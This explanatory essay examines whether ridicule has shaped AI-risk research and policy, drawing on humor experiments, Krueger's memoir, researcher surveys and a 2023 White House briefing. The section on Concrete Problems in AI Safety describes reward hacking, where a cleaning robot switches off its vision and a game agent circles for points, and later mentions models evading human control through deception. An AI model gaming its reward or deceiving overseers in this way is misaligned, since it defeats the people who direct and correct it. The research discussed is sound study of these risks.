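Researchers who fear ridicule may say less about AI risk at a conference or a budget meeting than they would in an anonymous survey. Ridicule could also change what they think, or lower their opinion of whoever issued a warning without changing their view of the warning itself. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested each of these effects in experiments, though mostly with material far removed from AI, such as a comedian's one-liners, a soccer manager's repeated firings and the supposed benefits of a foot powder.

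### Jeer pressure

*Is It You or Is It Me?* (Janes and Olson, 2000) reports two experiments on how watching ridicule affects bystanders. In the first, participants watched eight minutes of a stand-up comedian. One group heard him joke about another man, a second heard him tell the same jokes about himself, and a third heard jokes with no target. Everyone then rated how funny four cartoons were, on a sheet that already showed scores supposedly from previous participants. Janes and Olson had made up these scores and given the funniest cartoons the lowest ones. The group that had heard the comedian mock someone else gave ratings closer to the false scores than either other group did.

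They also played ring toss more timidly, tending to stand either right next to the peg, where they could hardly miss, or so far away that missing would not be embarrassing. People in the other two groups stood at a moderate distance, which earlier research had linked to a lower fear of failure.

The second experiment replaced the comedian with an instructor who kept making mistakes while showing how to change a bicycle tire. In one version he mocked himself, in another his assistant mocked him in the same words, and in a third there was no mockery. Again, people who had watched one person mock another conformed more and showed more fear of failure. They were also quicker to recognize words such as "humiliated" and "mocked" on a screen, compared with neutral words, which suggests they were thinking about rejection. Statistically, these thoughts accounted for the greater fear of failure but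 not for the conformity. Janes and Olson suggest that people may have conformed because they did not want to stand out.

Participants knew that a man on a videotape could not mock them, so the effect might be stronger among colleagues who can. But participants lost nothing by agreeing that a cartoon was dull, and someone who has studied AI risk for ten years has more reason to resist the pressure to conform. Janes and Olson also expected that watching ridicule would make people less creative, but in three experiments those who watched it did no worse on creative tasks than the control group. If that holds for scientists, mockery may not stop them from having unusual ideas, though it could stop them from mentioning those ideas at work.

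Ridicule can also change how its targets behave. Janes and Olson cite a 1981 experiment in which university students received course handouts with cartoons mocking people who skipped the reading, handouts that insulted such people without humor, or a gentle reminder. Those who got the cartoons did best on a surprise quiz. This may be because a person who objects to an insult looks justified, while one who objects to a joke looks like a poor sport. A scientist can escape jokes about AI risk by working on something else, much as the students could escape the cartoons' mockery by doing the reading.

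The pressure to conform can favor either side. Janes and Olson's participants moved toward whatever they believed other people had said. An official whose colleagues all seem to find AI takeover silly is therefore likely to say less about it after watching them mock someone. So is a skeptic in a Berkeley group house where everybody expects catastrophe, after hearing the housemates make fun of Yann LeCun. Jokes told among friends may make each side more uniform.

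The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that such silences reinforce themselves, a process she called the spiral of silence. People notice which opinions seem to be losing ground, and many who hold those opinions keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is, which silences more people. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 officials privately worry about AI risk. If one in five of the worried officials says so, while three in five of the others openly scoff, a newcomer hears 12 officials express worry and 24 scoff, and concludes that two-thirds of the department finds the idea silly. A minister who asked around would be misled in the same way, even though no official had changed their mind.

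Noelle-Neumann's theory depends on people fearing isolation, but thoughts of rejection did not explain the conformity in the tire experiment. Surveys since 1974 have also generally found only a weak link between feeling outnumbered and staying silent. So jeer pressure makes a spiral of silence about AI risk plausible, but finding one would require asking officials or scientists what they believe, what they say at work and what they think their colleagues believe.

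### How far jokes persuade

On average, humor changes beliefs only slightly. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies from several fields and found a correlation of 0.13 between humor and persuasion. If one group hears a funny message and an equally large group hears a plain one, this correlation corresponds to a gap of about 0.26 standard deviations between the groups' averages (2r/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation). If opinions in each group follow a bell curve, a random person who heard the funny message will be more persuaded than a random person who heard the plain one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if humor had no effect.

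Humor had a larger effect on what people knew (r = 0.23) than on their attitudes (0.12) or what they intended to do (0.09). Moderately funny messages persuaded better than very mild or very funny ones. These figures measure how much humor helps the message that contains it, whereas a joke about AI risk has to weaken someone else's claim, which may be easier or harder.

One reason for the small effect may be that audiences do not count jokes as arguments. In one experiment, 204 undergraduates read a funnier or more serious version of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy, with or without his name. They read the funny versions about as closely as the serious ones but were more inclined to dismiss them as just a joke, and the funny versions were no more persuasive at first. A week later, the comic version had become more persuasive. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect and usually explain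 it as people remembering a message after forgetting why they discounted it. But Walter and colleagues looked for a sleeper effect of humor across many studies and did not find one, so there is little support for the idea that jokes about AI risk become more persuasive over time.

Satirical news is closer to the mockery that AI risk attracts, because it usually has a target. Burgers and Brugman combined seventy experiments on satirical news in 2022 and found that it does not, by default, change attitudes. *More engagement equals more persuasion?* (2025) notes that some individual studies have found large effects, some small ones and some none. The results may differ partly because researchers compare satire with different things. If the satire is about a politician, a serious article about that politician may also change readers' opinion of them, while an article on an unrelated subject should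 not. The same piece of satire could therefore appear to have a large effect in one experiment and little or none in another.

A small average effect can also hide larger effects that cancel out. *Cognitive, emotional and excitative responses to satirical news* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants watched three satirical or three regular news videos on the same topics. The positive emotions that satire aroused pulled attitudes in opposite directions, leaving no overall effect. In the University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026), the communication researcher Nicholas Carcioppolo concludes from a survey and an experiment that whether humorous health messages persuade people depends on the audience.

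The effects of jokes about groups seem to vary in the same way. In experiments that Janes and Olson summarize, Olson and two colleagues found that hearing jokes about lawyers or men did not change listeners' attitudes toward them. In another experiment, participants who recited jokes about Newfoundlanders, whom other Canadians sometimes stereotype, afterwards expressed more negative stereotypes than people who had recited harmless jokes. Sexist jokes made men who were already hostile to women more likely to think that sexism was acceptable. Effective altruists are probably more like lawyers than like a marginalized minority, since many are well-paid graduates. If so, a joke about them may have little effect on neutral listeners and more on people who already despise them or who repeat the joke.

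Satire that corrects a factual error differs from other ridicule because it also informs the audience. *Fighting lies with facts or humor* (Boukes and Hameleers, 2022) found that satirical and plain fact-checks were equally good at reducing agreement with false claims. Plain fact-checks worked particularly well on people who already agreed with the correction, whereas satirical ones worked regardless of people's prior views. Under some conditions, though, satire increased hostility between political camps. A comedian with a sound factual objection to AI risk could therefore expect to be as persuasive as a serious critic, but might also increase hostility. The fact-checkers knew which claims were false, but nobody has settled whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a comedian can correct a bad statistic in a warning but not the warning itself.

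### What satire does to a person's reputation

Satire seems to do more damage to people than to ideas. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025) describes experiments by Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker on whether humor makes criticism gentler. They first showed more than 1,300 people a YouTube video about one of 20 famous men. Half saw a parody and half saw direct criticism. For the quarterback Tom Brady, for instance, the parody was about his deflated-football scandal, and the direct criticism was a press conference about his part in it. Viewers rated the two kinds of video as equally critical, but those who saw a parody rated the man's reputation lower.

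A comedy sketch and a press conference differ in many ways besides humor, so the later experiments are more convincing. Jazaieri and Rucker showed nearly 300 people a photograph of the soccer manager José Mourinho alone, with a headline criticizing his employment troubles, or with one mocking them. The satirical headline again led to the lowest ratings of him. The same happened with a fictitious man, whom nobody could have disliked beforehand, and with a famous woman.

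Jazaieri and Rucker argue that satire does more harm than direct criticism because it dehumanizes people, which Jazaieri told DW can include merely forgetting that someone has complex emotions. In a study of 185 people, those who saw the satirical headline rated Mourinho as less capable of acting with intention, thinking at a high level and feeling emotion. Another experiment, with 477 people, tested a remedy. After watching a clip about Kevin Burns, a former head of the e-cigarette company Juul, some participants imagined a pleasant conversation with him and others imagined an outdoor scene. Satire did more harm than direct criticism among those who imagined the outdoor scene, but not among those who imagined the conversation.

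Many people know Eliezer Yudkowsky or the effective altruists only through hostile articles and have never had a pleasant conversation with them. These experiments suggest that satire could make such people think less of them than sober criticism would. It is less clear how long the effect would last, because participants gave their ratings soon after seeing a video or headline. The evidence on political comedy is also mixed. Kellogg Insight cites one study in which viewers of political comedy thought better of the US Congress than viewers of ordinary political news, and another in which Tina Fey's impression of Sarah Palin reduced approval of Palin.

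Jazaieri and Rucker measured opinions of their targets as people, and none of the targets was giving a warning. Someone can think less of a person and still believe that person's warning, so it took a separate test to find out whether damage to a scientist's reputation also makes people doubt the scientist's claims.

### Motives and competence

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, ran such a test on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from 39 states. Each participant read 12 scientific claims, mixed with others that served as distractions. The 12 claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would have firm opinions about them. One was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six claims appeared alone, and each of the other six came with a different criticism of the study or the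 scientist. Participants rated the truth of each claim on a six-point scale.

The table shows how far each criticism lowered belief in a claim, compared with the claim's average rating when it appeared alone. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, the change divided by the standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| What participants learned | Drop among students | Drop among adults |
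|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
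| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The first four rows do not differ from one another by a statistically significant amount, and the last two do not differ significantly from zero. News that a company had paid the scientist harmed the claim about as much as news that the study lacked a control group, while doubts about the scientist's ability did almost no harm. Faked data in the study did no more damage than an honest flaw in it, even though faked data discredits both the scientist and the result. Barnes and colleagues suggest that one serious accusation may remove most of the trust there is to lose.

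If the same holds for AI risk, jokes about Yudkowsky's lack of a degree or his Harry Potter fan fiction should matter less than the accusation that AI companies spread fear to sell their products. That accusation alleges a conflict of interest and doesn't need a joke to work. Geoffrey Hinton weakened it in his own case by leaving Google before he spoke out. It should also work against skeptics who run companies, such as LeCun. Calling rationalists a cult attacks both their competence and their integrity. Saying that they can no longer think for themselves attacks their competence, while telling stories about coercive workshops attacks their integrity, and on this evidence the stories should do more harm.

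The word "doomer" fits neither category well. It implies that someone is gloomy by temperament, so their forecast of catastrophe is better evidence about them than about AI. Barnes and colleagues tested nothing similar. An experiment could test the word's effect by showing people the same warning from the same scientist, described at random as a "doomer", a "safety researcher" or simply a scientist. It could ask separately whether they trust the scientist and whether they believe the warning, since the answers might differ. Charli Carpenter's survey on "killer robots" suggests that a lurid name for a campaign need not change support for its aims, but she tested a label for weapons rather than an insult to a person.

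Applying these findings to AI risk involves some guesswork. Participants had no views about the foot powder, but many people already have views about AI, if only from films, and one sentence about a scientist would probably move them less. In the misconduct examples, an official ethics committee had found the fabrication, which is far more credible than a columnist's jibe. The scientists also had no chance to reply. Barnes and his coauthors have said they would like others to show the same effect, preferably with different methods.

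Experts may react differently. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more to credibility than the source of funding. They suggest this may be because the study surveyed scientists. Scientists can judge a study for themselves when they know the field, so they have less need to ask who paid for it. But a chemist who doesn't know AI research and hears that AI warnings are a marketing trick is in much the same position as the students who read about foot powder.

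The satirical headline in Jazaieri and Rucker's study made Mourinho seem less capable of higher thought, but Barnes and colleagues found that doubts about a scientist's ability did not reduce belief in scientific claims. Satire might therefore badly damage a scientist's reputation but leave belief in the scientist's findings largely unchanged. To test this, researchers would have to satirize a scientist and then ask participants whether they believe the science.

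### When the people warning make the jokes

People who warn of disasters sometimes use humor themselves. On May 16, 2011, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Preparedness 101*, a blog post in which Ali Khan advised Americans to prepare for a zombie apocalypse. He reasoned that a household with the supplies to survive zombies could also survive a hurricane or a pandemic. The blog had been getting about 80 page views an hour. According to the National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015), it then got about 30,000 an hour, and more than 2.3 million within a week. The CDC followed up with zombie e-cards, a novella and lesson plans, and later called the campaign "a very effective platform" on its page *Zombie Preparedness*.

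Julia Fraustino and Liang Ma tested whether the joke made anyone better prepared. For *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign* (2015), they randomly assigned university students to read either Khan's post or an otherwise identical one about natural disasters. They also varied whether the message appeared in social or traditional media. Students who read about zombies reported significantly weaker intentions to get an emergency kit, make a plan or look for more information.

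The students were a convenience sample, and those who intended to buy bottled water may not have bought it. But they were randomly assigned, so the zombies probably caused the difference. The technical communication scholar Ryan Cheek reaches a similar conclusion through rhetorical analysis in *Zombie Ent(r)ailments In Risk Communication*, arguing that the campaign's apocalyptic framing undermined its educational aims.

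Even so, the campaign may have done more good than a serious one would have. Suppose a serious post persuades a fraction s of its readers to prepare, while a funny post reaches k times as many people and persuades a fraction h. The funny post does more good if kh is greater than s. At the CDC's peak, k was roughly 30,000/80, or 375, so the zombie post could have done more good even if it persuaded a far smaller fraction of its readers. This depends on h being above zero. Fraustino and Ma compared the zombie post with a serious post rather than with no post, so their main result doesn't show whether the joke persuaded a few people to prepare or put some off.

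Advocates who want to reach millions of people might accept some loss of seriousness in exchange for a larger audience. That trade is worse for a scientist testifying before a committee of 20 legislators. All 20 will hear the testimony whether or not it is funny, so humor adds no listeners to make up for any loss of seriousness.

Jokes that speakers make about themselves may be safer than jokes about the danger. In their third experiment, Janes and Olson showed participants a lesson on writing haiku. When the professor made fun of himself, participants found him warmer, respected him more and did better on a later creativity test than when he made fun of someone else or made no jokes. But in a 1976 study that Janes and Olson cite, men judged a man who ran himself down to be less intelligent and less confident than one who ran down others. Women had a more favorable impression of the man who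 ran himself down. Such a joke is probably less risky for a well-known professor than for an unknown blogger whom readers already suspect of being a crank.

Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* (2021) mocks people who ignore a real danger. Two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy life on Earth. The president puts them off. The hosts of a cheerful morning show banter with them until one astronomer screams that everyone is going to die, and becomes an internet joke. McKay meant the comet as an allegory of climate change, but people who worry about AI can easily see themselves in the astronomers.

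Jazaieri and Rucker's experiments suggest that such a film could lower viewers' opinion of the politicians and broadcasters they recognize in it. That is not the same as getting viewers to act, and Walter and colleagues found that humor had its weakest effect on intentions. Comparing people who watched the film with people who did not would help little, because those who choose a satire about climate change probably cared about the climate already. A fair test would assign people at random to watch the film or another comedy, then check a few weeks later whether they had done anything differently.

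## Has ridicule held back AI safety as a research field?

A research field depends on the people who review its papers, supervise its students and hire its graduates. For AI safety, those people were mostly AI researchers. Before about 2015, few of them wanted to discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and some laughed at the idea. It is hard to tell whether this ridicule kept the field small, because the field also had few results to show.

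### A student in Montreal

David Krueger went into AI largely because he feared that it could wipe out humanity. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then a leading center for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In *Diary of a Doomer*, his memoir of those years, he recalls wondering whether the experts had good reasons not to worry or were looking forward to being replaced. He found that most had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, he said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

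Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the following year and annoyed nearly every AI researcher Krueger knew. He thinks they engaged with the subject only because the press coverage made them feel they had to defend themselves. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, said at the time that people were worried because they read too much science fiction. Bengio sent the research group a radio interview in which he played down the danger. Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists, and 66 replies followed, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger says that in this period virtually everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fearmongering.

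This is one campaigner's memory of events more than ten years ago, and some of it does not sound like shunning. When Krueger was a master's student, a famous professor who thought he was wrong sent him 11 emails about it, and Krueger went on to earn a doctorate and become a professor. But someone who quietly changed subject after the same reaction would not have written a memoir like this.

Even eminent researchers were dismissed. Stuart Russell, coauthor of the standard AI textbook, brought up the danger of AI at a major AI conference in 2013. In the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger says that deep learning researchers wrote Russell off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the hand-programmed approach that machine learning had displaced.

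### Other reasons to stay away

In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 article for *New Scientist*, Krueger blames culture and history for his colleagues' attitude. AI had been through several cycles of hype that came to nothing. By 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and worked on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were quick to call them ignorant, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

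On this account, warnings about superhuman AI were ridiculed partly because grand claims had embarrassed the field before, and such a warning sounded like another grand claim. Some senior researchers also worried that a paper on how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI would hurt funding, and they contacted the people who wrote it.

Researchers also had little to experiment on. Krueger notes that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system would kill everyone, and in 2013 no system came close to the abilities that worried him. Deep learning was also once a fringe topic, but unlike AI safety, its methods could be tested in a contest. At a summer program in 2009, Krueger heard a five-minute lecture on it that ended with the conventional wisdom that neural networks "don't work". Three years later, Geoffrey Hinton's team used a neural network to win the most competitive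 image recognition contest, and many researchers soon joined the field.

AI safety's early papers did not help its standing among researchers. Yudkowsky's institute published his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition, the idea behind Roko's basilisk, and much of the later discussion took place on blogs. A machine learning researcher who wanted a theorem or an experiment could reasonably have stopped reading without feeling any contempt. The online essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that arguments that AI could cause extinction get harder to make as a listener's standards of evidence get more conservative, to the point where many researchers don't consider extinction at all.

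These explanations overlap with ridicule, because people who ridicule a subject do not read its papers or send it their best students. Its papers then stay weak, and the ridicule seems justified. Separating the effects would require knowing how researchers would have responded to equally weak papers on a subject that nobody ridiculed.

By 2015 skeptics and believers in AI risk were closer than their tone suggested. Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015) joked that both wanted a couple of bright people to start on the problem, without panic or bans, and differed only in emphasis.

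### The cleaning robot

The paper that did most to make the subject respectable is about an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote that one need not invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents productively, and that extreme scenarios can lead to speculation that lacks precision. They described five problems instead:

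- *Side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- *Reward hacking*: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- *Oversight*: it has to learn which stray objects people want to keep, although it can't ask about every candy wrapper.
- *Safe exploration*: it may try out mopping strategies, but must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
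- *Changed surroundings*: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase shows how a small example can lead to a hard problem. A designer can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a building that it should leave alone. The obvious remedy is to penalize change in general, so that the robot loses points in proportion to the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's current state sᵢ and its starting state s₀. But such a robot would also resist changes that people make, because those increase the distance too. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that only the robot's own effects count. The difficulty is then defining "nothing", since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box across the room may cause harm.

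The vase example follows the logic of the paperclip maximizer without the end of the world. A system that scores only one feature of its surroundings gives no weight to the others, and may wreck them for a tiny gain. A reader could work on this problem without having any opinion about extinction, and could test a solution in a simulation that afternoon. Examples from real systems soon followed. In late 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but scored more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while its boat caught fire.

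Krueger says strangers at conferences stopped mocking him in the same year, when a top machine learning conference first hosted a workshop on AI safety. When he explained that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and tell him about their own work in computer vision. He felt they were politely changing the subject, as one might with a member of a cult. The paper had won respect for a set of engineering problems, but hardly any for the fear that had led some people to study them. In his view, it took large language models to convince the rest of the field that the problems were real.

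### Twenty-two words

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Krueger says he initiated it. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The statement went first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and then to the major AI companies, where some employees signed it.

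The sentence has 22 words and proposes no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a list of 30 interventions would have diluted the message, and that a short text could unite people who disagreed about which risks mattered and what to do. An open letter that March calling for a pause had collected more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading AI companies.

Since the statement gives no reasons, its force came from the names below it. The Center for AI Safety verified each by email or personal contact. They included:

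- the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic;
- Russell and his textbook coauthor, Peter Norvig;
- Ian Goodfellow and Bengio, two of the three authors of the standard textbook on deep learning;
- Andrew Barto, an author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning;
- David Silver and Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlphaGo and the GPT models;
- professors from Chinese universities, and a former president of Estonia.

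Meta's leaders, including Yann LeCun, did not sign. Even so, after that day nobody could accurately say that only outsiders worried about extinction.

Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private. He said that even AI researchers believed there were only a handful of doomers, but that many people would admit to concerns in private. If he was right, worried researchers were in a spiral of silence, in which people keep quiet because they think few others share their view, and their silence makes the view seem even rarer. Hendrycks had an obvious interest in saying this, but surveys give his claim some support.

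The statement also drew more respectful criticism than jokes about Mars. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) agreed that recent advances brought new risks, but questioned whether extinction was among humanity's most urgent problems. They found it odd that people warning about extinction still felt ignored when Downing Street and the White House had already mentioned the risk.

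### What researchers say when asked

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey conducted in the fall of 2023. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people (15%) took part. Each was randomly assigned one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

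| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row describes one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet respondents gave it a higher figure, presumably because the wording suggested how the disaster could happen. The numbers are therefore rough. The same researchers' forecasts have also held up poorly. Together they gave a 50% chance that AI would solve long-standing open problems in mathematics within 27 years, and it was doing so within about three.

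The low response rate, about 15%, is a more serious problem than it first appears. On a separate question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. If fewer than about 49% of the researchers who did not reply would have said the same, fewer than half of everyone contacted would hold that view (0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%). A gap of nine percentage points between people who answer surveys and people who don't is quite possible, so the true median may be under 5%. But even if only 30% of those who did not reply held that view, about a third of everyone contacted would still give such outcomes at least a 5% chance.

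Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation to the survey, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known they would be asked about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5%, so people already convinced of doom are unlikely to have produced the result.

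These answers also help show whether researchers' beliefs changed or only their willingness to speak. Grace recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that when she first ran the survey in 2016, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5%. It was 5% again in 2023, and the mean had fallen from 14% to 9% within a year. Public warnings multiplied over those seven years, but the typical researcher's estimate did not rise, so at least part of the increase must have come from people becoming more willing to speak. Part of it also came from researchers who had changed their minds, such as Bengio and Hinton, who had both played down the danger earlier.

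*Four mindset disagreements* warns that giving a probability when a survey asks for one is little evidence that someone seriously considers the outcome. The 2023 answers support this. About 54% of respondents called the alignment problem (getting AI to do what people actually want) very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on. About 55% also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Ridicule may have taught them that attitude, but it could also come from years of answering questions about films like *The Terminator*.

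The results of a University College London survey are compatible with Grace's, although the two seem to conflict. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's team asked researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction but is certain that fraudsters will misuse AI may well name the fraudsters. According to AI Impacts, only about 4% of the people invited took part, so this sample is open to even more doubt than Grace's.

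*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth held both views. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

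Many respondents did not know the literature. 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means the two share about 5% of their variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

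Field then randomly gave each participant one of four texts: an excerpt from Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Readers liked Russell best, but no text clearly changed what they believed. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Looking for damaged careers

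None of these surveys asked researchers whether they had hidden an interest in AI risk, dropped a project because it dealt with the subject, or rated a colleague lower for being interested in it. The evidence that stigma hurt careers is anecdotal. Krueger remembers mockery, Hendrycks describes private worries, and the statement's preamble says that people can find it hard to speak up. No study seems to have linked a rejected paper, a refused grant or a lost job to the subject of AI risk.

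Interviews could have filled this gap. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed around 100 AI researchers about their perceptions of risk. Field used 42 of the transcripts to compile his list of common objections, which includes the claims that human-level AI is too far away to worry about and that people can always turn it off. Because the list covers only reasons for rejecting the argument, it would leave out anyone who accepted the argument but feared for their reputation.

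Publication counts are also weak evidence of whether ridicule has held the field back. AI research has grown enormously, so a rise in safety papers means little unless their share rose too, and that share depends on what counts as safety. After 2016, a researcher who privately feared extinction could publish on side effects or robustness without mentioning extinction. If stigma led people to choose less controversial labels, a count of papers would not show it.

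Money was less of an obstacle than the ridicule might suggest. Grace says funding for her kind of work has been easy to find, and her survey could afford to pay about 2,000 participants $50 each. In 2015, when Krueger's colleagues were still laughing at him, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. Donors could therefore replace some of the money that skeptical grant committees might have withheld, but they could not give researchers tenure. Relying on donors also tied the field more closely to effective altruism, which gave critics another reason to call it a clique.

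Researchers could measure stigma directly by sending the same technical paper to several hundred reviewers, with an introduction that mentions extinction in half the copies and only office robots in the rest. Because the technical work would be identical, a gap in scores between the two groups would show the penalty for the subject. The same design would work with job applications.

Without such a test, the timing of the field's growth is the best clue. People still mock AI risk in 2026, and politicians have joined in, yet the field has grown. It gained ground when it found problems that researchers could work on, and again when language models began to exhibit those problems. This suggests that a lack of results and of systems to study held the field back more than ridicule did. Ridicule probably delayed worried researchers from finding one another, and it may have turned away people who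 never wrote about it.

### Standing in 2026

The major AI companies now employ teams of safety researchers, and the British government has its own institute for testing advanced models. Britain's science ministry also published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues. Its many contributors include believers and skeptics who once answered each other in the press. Among them are Hinton and Russell, as well as Arvind Narayanan, who had criticized the extinction statement three years earlier, and his frequent coauthor Sayash Kapoor.

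The steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* included Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers contributed, along with government representatives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. Participants in such studies usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. A panel of specialists in AI risk can't show what an average AI researcher thinks, so people still use Grace's 2023 survey for that. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the first question from that survey to 241 language models and compared their answers with the 1,321 human ones. It describes the question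 of extinction as having moved "from the margins to mainstream" debate.

Journals have also become more willing to publish work on AI risk. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the survey by Grace and colleagues, and in 2024 *Science* published a paper on managing extreme AI risks whose 25 authors include Bengio and Krueger. Skeptics are now the ones who seldom publish in journals. Swoboda and colleagues name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one of the few exceptions.

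## Has ridicule changed AI policy?

Ridicule could affect policy in two ways. Officials might avoid the subject of AI risk for fear of looking foolish, or opponents of regulation might give its supporters a name, such as "doomer", that makes their proposals easy to dismiss. The first effect is hard to document, because a minister who drops an idea to avoid ridicule is unlikely to say so. Labels are used in public, so researchers can track them across policy debates and compare opinion and law before and after. But politicians use labels most when the subject has just entered the news, and the news can change opinion and law by itself.

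### Laughter at the White House

On March 30, 2023, a reporter asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. According to the White House transcript, the reporter said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre gave a standard answer, saying that the administration had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October, that it addressed a number of the letter's concerns, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

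The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, evidently Yudkowsky, who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this did not sound good. The transcript records laughter, and Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" the reporter asked. She repeated that there was a process. When he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was "taking this very seriously". After more laughter, she thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter apologized for raising "a little more serious topic", an American journalist detained in Russia.

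It is unclear whether people in the room laughed at the prediction, the reporter's deadpan understatement or the press secretary's awkward position. She gave the same answer before and after the laughter.

The government took several steps on AI safety over the next seven months. In May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts. On October 30, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, so federal policy now covered a version of the scenario that had amused the briefing room. Biden's deputy chief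 of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, so science fiction seems to have made the danger easier for Biden to take seriously.

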